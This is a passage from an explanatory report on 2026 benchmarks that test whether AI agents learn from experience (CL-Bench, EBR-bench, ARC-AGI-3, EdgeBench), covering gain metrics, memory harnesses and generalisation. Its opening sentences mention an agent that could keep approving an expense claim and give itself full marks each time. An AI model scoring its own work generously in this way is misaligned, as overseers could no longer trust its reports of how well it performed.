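That robustness suggests much of the useful signal came from the model's own judgement of the task and the files. Such judgement is most useful when a careful reader could tell what good work looks like. It would not have helped with the £82 dinner, because nothing in the claim shows that the company needs names. Without Priya's message, the agent could approve the claim seven more times and give itself full marks each time.

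## Tests of improvement across a series of tasks

Two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 test whether agents get better as they work through a series of tasks. In Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench), models from early 2026 learned facts about a database or a radio band fairly well, but hardly learned to exploit poker opponents with fixed habits. In EBR-bench, agents play the same board game repeatedly. In July, models did not improve with practice, but by the autumn several newer ones did. Both benchmarks kept the models' weights fixed, so agents could store what they learned only in text and files.

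### Why a high score doesn't show learning

Suppose one agent handles 90% of expense claims correctly in both its first and tenth weeks, while another improves from 40% to 55%. The first is more useful, but only the second shows a gain that may reflect learning after deployment. Its score may also have risen because the later claims were easier.

One way to separate learning from existing skill is to run the same agent twice on the same series of tasks. In one run, the agent keeps what it learns from earlier tasks. In the other, it starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, and its score is the stateless baseline. The difference between the two scores, called the gain, shows what experience contributed, because tasks the agent already finds easy are easy in both runs. Tan and colleagues made a similar comparison between learning agents and a frozen copy.

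Raw gains are hard to compare across tasks. An agent with a baseline of 0.95 out of 1 can gain at most 0.05, however well it learns. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with experience − stateless baseline) / (maximum score − stateless baseline)

If an agent averages 0.55 with experience and 0.40 without, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is

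(0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25

It has captured a quarter of the available improvement. A negative result means that experience made the agent worse.

Ranking agents by score and by gain can produce different orders. In CL-Bench's software series, ACE, the growing playbook described in an earlier section, had the highest total of any system, 11.6 out of 19, but the same agent scored 10.0 without memory, a gain of 1.6. Mem0, which stores facts, came second with 11.1 but gained 3.0.

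Gain can also mislead if it is reported alone. In a series about disease survival, the system with the largest gain had the worst score even with experience, because its score without experience was worse still. A company choosing an agent needs to know both the gain and the score.

Several other benchmarks of learning over a series of tasks appeared in 2026, including AgentCL in June, the Continual Learning Exam in October and Continual AutoResearch in November. The best system on the Continual Learning Exam cleared 47.7% of levels. Working out how much of that was due to learning would also require the system's score without experience.

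### Six series with something to discover

CL-Bench, published in June 2026 by researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the data company Snorkel AI, has 301 problems in six series. Each series has a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working through its problems. Agents also have to start well below the maximum score, and earlier problems have to reveal something useful for later ones. Problems from an ordinary benchmark would not work because they are usually independent of one another. Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each series.

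The table shows how much Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned in each series when the harness kept the whole history in the model's prompt. The gains are calculated from the totals that Asawa and colleagues report.

| Series | Problems | What the agent can learn | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth patterns shared by three shops | 71% |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | Where the data is and how it is coded | 25% |
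| Mapping a radio band | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two Python libraries | 19 | How the code and tests are organised | 23% |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits predict survival across studies | 7% |
| Playing poker | 120 | The habits of three computer opponents | 3% |

The average is 25.4%, the highest of the twelve systems in the paper. Almost half of it comes from the furniture sales series, and without that series the average would be 16%.

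The furniture series also rewards a simple kind of learning. Each year the agent receives the past year's sales from one of three shops and has to forecast demand at all three for the next five years. The older records disappear from the company's system, but the agent's working folder carries over. An agent that saves each year's file soon has several years of data from different shops, while one that starts afresh has only one year from one shop. Much of the gain may therefore come from having more data.

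In the radio series, the agent has to report every transmitter that uses a band of frequencies, though some fall silent for long stretches. Unless the agent keeps a list of the transmitters it found in earlier scans, it can report only those it picks up at that moment.

Poker requires a system to turn experience into a strategy. The opponents are simple programs, one of which calls every bet and never bluffs. An expert strategy that exploits their habits would win about 9.5 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet, used here as the unit of profit). Sonnet 4.6 won 2.8 per hand with its history in the prompt and 2.6 without it. Five of the twelve systems did worse with experience. When Sonnet had to keep its own notes, its total winnings fell from 317 big blinds to 115.

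The disease series is also difficult, because the agent receives patient records from one study at a time, and each study uses different column names and a biased sample of patients. The agent gets no score between studies, so it must notice for itself which patterns hold across them. The experts thought these patterns were learnable, but most systems made little progress or got worse.

These percentages depend on the chosen maximum, which is sometimes unattainable. In the software series, an agent reaches the maximum only if it fixes every bug in one step, without first opening the code. If the best realistic performance were ten steps per bug, the maximum would drop from 1 to 0.775, and Sonnet's normalised gain would rise from 23% to 35% with no change in its behaviour. A gain of 25% therefore doesn't mean that an ideal learner would have improved four times as much.

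### A database that changes halfway

The database series shows how remembered facts can first help and then harm. The database contains Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments, and its tables and columns have obscure names. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent has to answer 40 questions and can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer scores

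1 − (queries used / 15)

and a wrong answer scores zero.

One question asks for the number of verified purchases of electronics. An agent that remembers that electronics are group "g2" and that the "vrf" column marks verified purchases needs one query and scores 0.93, while an agent that first has to find these facts may need three queries and score 0.80. Agents without memory often scored zero, so experience also helped agents get any answer at all.

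After question 20, a migration changes the database, and the agent has to notice what changed. A new column has updated prices for electronics, but the old price column is still there. The dates of musical instrument reviews move to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old date entries disappear. A new column for verified purchases covers only 70% of office product reviews.

This is a realistic trap because an outdated query can still run and return a plausible price from the old column, with no error message. Asawa and colleagues found that frontier agents often kept their early, incorrect beliefs even after receiving feedback that their answers were wrong.

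Sonnet 4.6 did best in this series when it ran in Claude Code. It scored 22.1 out of 40 with experience and 8.2 without, a normalised gain of 43.6%. These scores cover both halves of the series, so they don't show separately how well the agent recovered from the migration.

### Plain context against memory systems

CL-Bench's best-known result is that keeping the whole history in the prompt worked better than special memory systems. The fairest comparisons are between systems that use the same model. In this table, "score" is how far the system got from the stateless score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 towards the maximum, averaged over the six series, and "cost" is for one run through all six.

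| Model | Method | Gain | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in the prompt | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in the prompt | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
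| Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |

The plain method had the best score with both models. But on gain, it tied with Mem0 with GPT-5.4, and its lead over Claude Code with Sonnet was well within the margin of error. The evidence is much stronger against ACE and the notepad than against memory systems in general. ACE was the most expensive of the twelve systems and ranked tenth by gain.

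ACE had raised scores considerably on AppWorld's simulated apps, but its gain was almost zero over 90 scans in CL-Bench's radio series. This may be because a playbook suits general advice better than an exact list of frequencies, but Asawa and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The margins of error are also too small. Asawa and colleagues ran every learning agent except Codex five times, but measured each agent's stateless baseline only once per series. In the results for individual series, each gain has the same margin of error as the score with experience, so the margin leaves out chance variation in the baseline. In the software series, the five systems with GPT-5.4 had stateless totals between 8.1 and 10.0. Differences between the harnesses may explain part of this spread, but it is larger than most of the gains in that series.

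The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives slightly different figures. Sonnet with its whole history and Sonnet in Claude Code tie at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gets 22.4% and plain context gets 18.9%. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the twelve systems from the paper. The newest model among them was Claude Opus 4.7, from April, so CL-Bench provides no evidence about that autumn's models.

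A longer series might also favour memory systems more. CL-Bench's series have between 12 and 120 problems, and an agent in a real job could meet far more problems than fit in its prompt. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also did not test methods that train the weights. Snorkel AI was still working on human scores for comparison.

### Reusing old lessons and taking in new ones

Two agents can have the same gain for different reasons. One may adapt quickly after each change but retain little of what it learned before, while the other adapts slowly but reuses more of what it learned. Asawa and colleagues distinguish these cases by dividing each series into phases, such as the questions before and after the database migration.

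On the first problem of a new phase, the agent has only its earlier experience to go on, so any gain there counts as stability. On later problems it has also had feedback from the new phase, and gains there count as plasticity. If f is the share of problems that open a phase, then

normalised gain = f × G₁ / H + (1 − f) × G₂ / H

G₁ is the average gain on those opening problems, G₂ is the average gain on the rest, and H is the maximum minus the stateless baseline. The first term measures stability and the second measures plasticity.

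The database series has two phases, so two of its 40 problems open a phase and f is 0.05. Suppose an agent's baseline is 0.2, so H is 0.8. The agent loses 0.3 on the opening problems because it relies on old facts, but gains 0.25 on the others. Its stability is 0.05 × (−0.3) / 0.8, or about −0.02, and its plasticity is 0.95 × 0.25 / 0.8, or about 0.30. Their sum is about 0.28, so a serious mistake at the migration barely lowers the total.

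The first question is one of those two opening problems, and agents have no experience when they answer it. In the database series, the measure of stability therefore depends on a single question per run. Averaging over all six series gives better evidence, but it is still much weaker than the evidence for plasticity.

With that caution, Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable system, though it was slower to take in new information. Plain context and Claude Code were the most plastic. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no stability, which suggests they learned mainly within each phase and lost much of the benefit when the phase ended.

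An example from the furniture series shows how agents misuse experience. After scoring 0.945, an agent decided that it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and its next forecast was almost flat, at about 230 a year. When its score fell to 0.936, it decided that the forecast had been too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. It had seen several years of sales by then, but it gave more weight to its latest impression.

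The other agent ignored useful evidence from earlier studies. In the fifteenth study of the disease series, it had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of them defined by traits missing from that study's data. The data from earlier studies included traits of this kind, but the agent decided that the 28 groups belonged to some other study and gave them all the same estimates. It scored 0.005, about what it would have scored by using the study's overall average for every group.

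The first agent needed to give old evidence more weight, and the second needed to recognise that old evidence applied, so more notes would probably not have helped either of them.

### Thirty games without improvement

EBR-bench tests a kind of learning closer to that in CL-Bench's poker series. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, based it on Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch chose the game because few people have written about it, so models are unlikely to know good strategies from training. One playthrough of the part used in the test has 21 possible objectives and takes a person two to four hours.

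Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 1, 2026) reported the first results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played the game up to 30 times. They had the rules, could take notes, and knew that only the last 20% of playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player achieved.

The models also kept making the basic mistake of taking too much "fatigue", the form damage takes in Earthborne Rangers. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player loses 3.5 cards per round and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, which left them fewer than eight rounds to complete objectives.

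The models also rarely tried different decks. Epoch sorted the possible decks into 32 broad types and estimated that the best deck could score twice as high as the worst. Yet each model played the type it used most in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another. A player with no reason to save effort in practice should explore much more.

Epoch then gave the models advice from an experienced player, and they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. A later, more detailed guide helped more. The models were evidently able to use some good notes that they had failed to write themselves, though in July they still performed far below the expert even with the advice.

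GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than the previous year's GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. But the newer models were already better in the first game, and Epoch saw no evidence that they had become better at learning.

### Comparing the models with people

The expert's score was not a fair comparison for beginners. Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch recruited 15 people with varying experience of games, including Earthborne Rangers, and had them play a text version as close as possible to the one the models played. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out early, and the best of the other 13 completed all 21 objectives.

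This is a useful baseline but a small one, and the players came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. Epoch also measured human and machine learning differently. For a model, as Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains,

learning score = (best of two games after practice) − (best of two games without practice)

The model plays the games without practice in a separate run, knowing that it has to score well immediately. A person can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch compared each participant's last two games with their first two. Participants knew that the first games would not count, which could have lowered those scores and made people seem to learn more than they did. Epoch found no sign of careless play in the game records, and expected low first scores anyway because the game is hard to learn.

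The learning score is similar to CL-Bench's gain, but its baseline isn't completely stateless, because the second game can benefit from the first. Epoch also reports the difference in objectives without dividing it by the room for improvement. Suppose one agent goes from 8 objectives to 13 and another from 14 to 19, out of a possible 21. Both have a learning score of 5, but their normalised gains would be 5/13, or 38%, and 5/7, or 71%.

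### An outside audit

At the end of July, Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch, reviewed the first version of EBR-bench. It praised the game as a test but was less satisfied with it as a test of continual learning. Agents could carry lessons forward only through their notes and compaction summaries, and Generality Labs said this set-up might not bring out the models' full ability.

The audit found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in place. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction and giving them more games. It also suggested switching off notes or compaction in some runs to see how much each contributed.

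Epoch accepted much of the criticism but few of the suggestions. It considers organising notes and coping with compaction part of the ability being tested. It also did not think agents could reasonably play with both notes and compaction switched off, since they go through compaction several times in one game. Its comparison of runs with and without practice, which it had already added by the time of the review, was a partial substitute. Epoch also tried runs of 18 games but dropped them in September because the extra games made little difference.

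Letting an agent manage its own notes makes sense when the aim is to predict how it will behave in an ordinary product, but poor notes may hide how much the model is able to learn. The July result is therefore good evidence that those models did not learn in that harness, and weaker evidence that they were unable to learn.

### GPT-6 Astra finds a shortcut

Scores then jumped with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the Epoch AI staff page of Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers. The card let a player avoid much of the planning around travel and fatigue. Earlier models and the best human participant had also used it, but those models had not discovered its full potential.

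Epoch banned the card in its September 22 update and removed it from the reference material. Epoch considered the strategy legitimate but wanted to measure broader learning rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". The ban had no significant effect on the scores of several other leading models it tested, so Epoch expects older results to remain comparable.

Finding a powerful card is a reasonable thing to learn from practice, and a similar discovery would be valuable in a company's work. But once an agent has found the card, the remaining games reveal little about whether it can learn anything else. A perfect score also doesn't show whether the agent discovered the card's value through practice or recognised it while reading the rules.

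Epoch also reported that, as of Astra's release, frontier models scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the best. These scores are still better evidence of skill than of learning, since a stronger model might score higher from the start, as GPT-5.5 did.

The same update added a harness in which one agent can direct up to four others, each playing its own game. Models had tended to repeat the same strategies, and Epoch wanted to see whether a team would explore more. The main leaderboard still uses a single agent.

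### Models that improve with practice

At the time of the audit, all the learning scores were negative or too close to zero to distinguish from chance. In October, however, Epoch reported that Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives when it had ten games instead of two, and that other frontier models completed two to three more. The gain of five came from one experimental setting. Epoch also observed that more capable models took better notes and learned more.

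In a later analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. This is slightly hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's five objectives, which also seem substantial, unless they depended on that particular setting.

"Almost as much as humans" describes improvement rather than skill, and two players can improve by the same amount but finish at very different skill levels. The claim also depends on how Ou compares a person's early games with a model's. Epoch's human learning scores may be too high for the reason above, and if they are, the models' improvement would be even closer to people's than the title suggests.

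The July finding was correct about the models Epoch tested, but it was out of date within months. It should no longer serve as evidence that agents with fixed weights can't learn from practice.

### Why the results differ

Models from the first half of 2026 had different results on the two benchmarks. GPT-5.4 captured a fifth of the available improvement in CL-Bench, while GPT-5.5 showed no measurable learning in EBR-bench. GPT-5.5 is the newer model, so release dates can't explain the difference, but what the agents had to learn might. CL-Bench's larger gains came from series in which an agent could save data or look up a fact it had already found. Agents gained very little in poker, where they had to develop a strategy, as in Earthborne Rangers.

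The tests also differ in their feedback. A database query returns its result at once, and the agent can trace a wrong answer to a particular misunderstanding. In Earthborne Rangers, a poor choice of deck may make the agent miss several objectives much later, and the agent has to discover for itself which events count as objectives. Tan and colleagues gave agents a written comment after every task, which is closer to what Priya provides than either of these.

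**Length** affects whether the harness can keep the whole history in the prompt, as CL-Bench's best method did. One game of Earthborne Rangers can fill the context window several times, so an agent playing it depends on notes and compaction from the start. An agent could do well on CL-Bench because its context window is large and still be bad at deciding what to write down.

**Harness** settings can change a score as much as practice does. In August, Epoch compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near the limit of the context window. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher at the lower threshold, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences amount to nearly three objectives, about the same as most frontier models' learning scores in October. Epoch now uses a threshold of 90% of the context window for Claude Fable models and 250,000 tokens for all other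 models.

A model's date matters most on EBR-bench, where learning scores rose from about zero to several objectives between July and October. CL-Bench has no comparable history because its leaderboard has not yet added the newer models. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, though that test measures learning within one new environment.

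The tasks within each benchmark are also very similar. CL-Bench changes the question but keeps the same database, opponents or shops, so it tests generalisation to closely related problems. EBR-bench repeats the same five-day introduction to the game, so its learning scores mainly measure practice at one task. The full campaign lasts 20 to 25 days, and Epoch has not yet used the later days. An agent could practise on the first five days and then be scored on the later ones, which would show whether what it learned still helped with new objectives.

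## Tests of learning inside one unfamiliar environment

An agent can also learn within a single task. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an agent works out a set of small games with no stated rules or goal. The best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September. EdgeBench, published in July, gives an agent at least 12 hours on one hard job and tracks how the agent's results improve. Neither benchmark changes the model's weights, and what the agent learns lasts only as long as the game or job.

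### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't help. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely on ideas that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist and walls block movement.

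Each game has several levels. The first is so easy that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept the game only if at least two finished every level. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that each game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all.

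The score follows Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If people need h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. The figure h is roughly the median among people who finished the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%, though official runs stop at five times the human figure to save money. Only moves in the game count, so the agent can think for as long as it likes between them.

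Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low. If it finishes only the first three levels and takes twice as many actions as humans, it scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%.

### From the first move to a plan

In an invented example game, the agent sees a grid containing a blue square, some grey walls, a striped cell and a red frame. It first presses each of the five keys once. Four move the square and the fifth does nothing, so the square is probably the player. The frame looks like a destination, so the agent moves the square there in six steps, crossing the striped cell on the way, but the square can't enter the frame.

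The agent now has to work out why. The square has turned white, and the record of earlier moves shows that it changed colour on the striped cell. Perhaps every crossing changes the colour, and the square can enter the frame only when their colours match. If so, another crossing will produce another colour. The agent goes back, the square turns red, and the agent returns to the frame and gets in. That takes seven more actions, for a total of 18. If the human figure is 12, the agent scores (12/18)², or 44%. On the next level, it can use what it learned about striped cells to plan a route before it moves.

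Early models often failed when forming a rule. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a model would decide it was playing Battleships or Pac-Man and be unable to give up the idea. The foundation can find such mistakes because it records the model's reasoning with each move. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

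Some harnesses force the agent to test its rules. Retrodict, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, records every game screen and requires a proposed rule to reproduce that history before the agent makes another move. In the invented game, this check would have ruled out the theory that the frame opens for any square that reaches it.

### Six months from 0.5% to 99.9%

The foundation tests frontier models on 55 semi-private games, which were deliberately made different from the 25 public ones. The table shows the best verified score at several dates, followed by the scores of the latest models. In the "notes only" column, the model carries forward only the notes it writes during the game. In the last column, the harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next.

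| Date (2026) | Model | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The March and July figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), and the June figure comes from *Continual Harness* (Karten). The September scores come from ARC Prize itself. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December scores, which the foundation released on the 4th.

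The scores up to July were very low. If every game had five levels, a model could score 6.7% by finishing only the first level of each game as efficiently as a person. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only slightly higher. But GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

### What the notes leave out

Astra's weights were the same in both columns, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what the model still had available when it chose its next move. Astra also used different amounts of reasoning for the two headline scores, so a comparison at equal effort is more informative.

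| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Cost | Reasoning preserved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning helped Astra a great deal when it had only its notes. When its reasoning was preserved, it did almost equally well at every level of effort in the table, and it cost less to run. A plausible explanation is that a model with only its notes has to rebuild much of its theory of the game at each move, and extra reasoning helps it do that.

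In the invented game, Astra might write the note "match the square to the frame". This gives its conclusion, but not the theories it had already rejected or how sure it was that stripes change the colour. If it relied on this note alone, it might waste moves retesting a rejected theory. Much of what the model learns during a game therefore seems to be in-context learning, held in working thoughts that it doesn't put in its notes.

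The second harness both preserves reasoning and uses compaction for long conversations, so the comparison doesn't show that preserved reasoning alone makes the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that the same two settings tripled GPT-5.6's scores. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Running each setting separately would show how much each contributes.

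The gap also doesn't show whether notes are a poor medium or Astra wrote poor notes. Letta and Epoch both found that models are worse at writing useful notes than at using them, which gives some support to the second explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 also got further with its notes than Astra did, scoring 81.2%.

### Model or harness?

The Schema harness has the model work through the invented game in explicit steps. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against the record of moves so far, and corrects it wherever its predictions are wrong. Once the program matches that record, the model can use it to try out plans without using any moves in the game.

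With the Schema harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% without it. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 98.98%. Zeng and colleagues did not change the models' weights, so Sol's 82-point gain may be due to the harness.

The scoring rule is the first of two reasons for caution. If a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. Suppose a game is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on any run. One run averages 75, but this rule raises the average to 82.5 even if the stronger model or setting makes no difference. Reruns can't explain most of an 82-point difference, but they inflate the final scores.

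The choice of games matters more. Public games are easier than private ones, and anyone designing a harness can study them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. For this reason, the foundation doesn't report public scores on its official leaderboard. Several harnesses have reached about 100% on the public games, including Tycho, which cost $2,986 to run.

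Comparing models in the same harness shows more clearly what the model contributes. With notes only, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference that must be due to the newer model. Preserving Sol's reasoning would not have closed this gap, since even tripling its score on the semi-private games would give only about 23%.

Harnesses can still help weaker models a lot. In June, Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone prize with a small open model that played by writing and running Python. It won the whole competition in December with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline, according to Faisal. But Tufa Labs built that system for these games, so it is unclear how well it would work on anything else.

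Models are also beginning to do work that harnesses used to do for them. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them, much as Schema requires a model to do. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the models. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with a general agent loop and ordinary file tools. Schema probably accounts for much of the July scores, but by September a model could do most of the same work without being told how.

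### A learning curve over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, tests learning over much longer tasks than the games in ARC-AGI-3, which take people a few minutes. Its 134 tasks include scientific problems, large software projects, office work, mathematical proofs and games, and take human experts an average of 57 hours.

The agent can run its own tests as often as it likes. It can also submit its work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had three 12-hour attempts at each task.

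The curve for a single task is often irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Averaged over all 134 tasks, however, each model's score follows a smooth S-shaped curve when time is on a logarithmic scale, a "log-sigmoid":

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, and S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. The agent reaches half of that ceiling at t_mid, and β controls how steeply the score rises. If S_max is 80, t_mid is 4 hours and β is 1, the agent scores 16 after one hour, 40 after four, 60 after twelve and 72 after thirty-six, so each further improvement takes much longer than the last.

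The log-sigmoid curve fits very closely. When fitted to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12-hour average to within a point, and the same shape held in smaller experiments lasting 28 and 72 hours. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors between 0.398 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid.

*EdgeBench* explains the curve by treating a task as a network of parts, each worth some of the score. Solving one part helps with those connected to it. If x is the fraction solved, and every solved part helps every unsolved part equally, progress is proportional to both fractions:

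dx/du = βx(1 − x)

where u is the logarithm of t / t_mid. Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to solve.

But an agent that learns nothing could produce the same curve. Suppose it submits random answers whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The expected best of n answers is

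100 × n / (n + 1) = 100 / (1 + 1/n)

This is a log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of one attempt and β = 1. The best score so far never falls, so it rises with repeated guessing and doesn't reflect an agent's later mistakes.

The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence of learning. A better test compares one long run with several fresh starts, because an agent that only guesses would do equally well either way. *EdgeBench* reports that agents did better with continuous experience than with independent restarts, and that a longer context window helped them retain what they had found. These results show that the agents were using their experience.

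### How fast is learning speeding up?

*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. The trend covers frontier models released since September 2025, and the paper came out in July 2026, so it includes at most about three doublings. Models from one developer also tend to share methods and data, so they are not fully independent evidence.

How much the doubling reveals about learning depends on the measure of speed. One candidate is t_mid, the time an agent takes to reach half its own ceiling. Another is the time it takes to reach some fixed score s, which the formula gives as

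t = t_mid × (s / (S_max − s))^(1/β)

Suppose two models both have t_mid = 4 hours and β = 1, but one has a ceiling of 60 and the other a ceiling of 80. The first takes 8 hours to reach a score of 40, and the second takes 4. The second is twice as fast by this measure, although both take 4 hours to get halfway to their ceilings.

A model that knows more at the start will reach a fixed score sooner, even if it learns no faster. It may also have a shorter t_mid, since its curve begins higher. CL-Bench corrects for this by subtracting a stateless baseline. The nearest equivalent here would be to subtract the score of each model's first serious attempt and measure how fast it improves from there.

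Differences in set-up could matter too. The GPT models ran in Codex and compacted their history at 256,000 tokens, while Claude Opus 4.8 mostly ran in Claude Code with a limit of a million tokens. If longer context helps agents retain what they learn, the difference in limits may explain part of any difference in speed between these models.

The record is too short to project this trend far ahead. The trend is consistent with results from ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench, where agents also became much better at unfamiliar tasks during 2026, but none of these results distinguishes faster learning from greater initial skill.

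### Generalisation or familiarity?

Astra's score may mean that the model can now work out situations unlike anything in its training, or that training has become so broad that small grid games with hidden rules are no longer unfamiliar. Developers could have trained models on huge numbers of generated games like these, or the models could have learned enough from other practice environments to do well on them.

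The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the puzzle colours by the right numbers, though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code.

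ARC-AGI-3's private games make this harder because they use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. The foundation also compared each new game with each of the others, checking whether one program could solve both in much less code than two separate programs. But a model could still learn general habits from lookalike games, such as trying every key first and watching for colour changes, and these would help with the private games.

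MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, gives another reason for doubt. Astra has an enormous lead on ARC-AGI-3, but it scored 61 on a general intelligence index, the same as GPT-5.6. Targeted training would produce a large jump on one kind of test, but so would an improvement at exploration if the index mostly measured other things.

The human participants also had relevant background, since they had spent years around objects and obstacles and many had presumably played video games. It therefore seems unreasonable to require a model to start with less background than a person. The narrower question is whether the model's ability extends beyond the kind of game it may have practised.

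A suitable test would use two new sets of games that people find equally easy. One set would keep the grids and keys of ARC-AGI-3, and the other would use a different format, perhaps text descriptions of machines with unlabelled controls. The designers would keep both sets secret until after the model's release. Doing about as well as people on both sets would support real generalisation. If the model did well on the grids but badly on the machines, familiarity with the grid format would be the better explanation for its success.

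Developers could test how much of the improvement comes from training on lookalike games by training two copies of a model, one with such games and one without, and comparing them on the private set. A harder benchmark would not settle the question by itself, since a model might fail it merely because it was harder. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, is meant to test a different ability, inventing new ideas. Until someone runs a more direct test, the evidence supports the claim that models have improved at working out small, closed worlds, but not any claim about how far that improvement extends. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

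### A better player that hasn't practised

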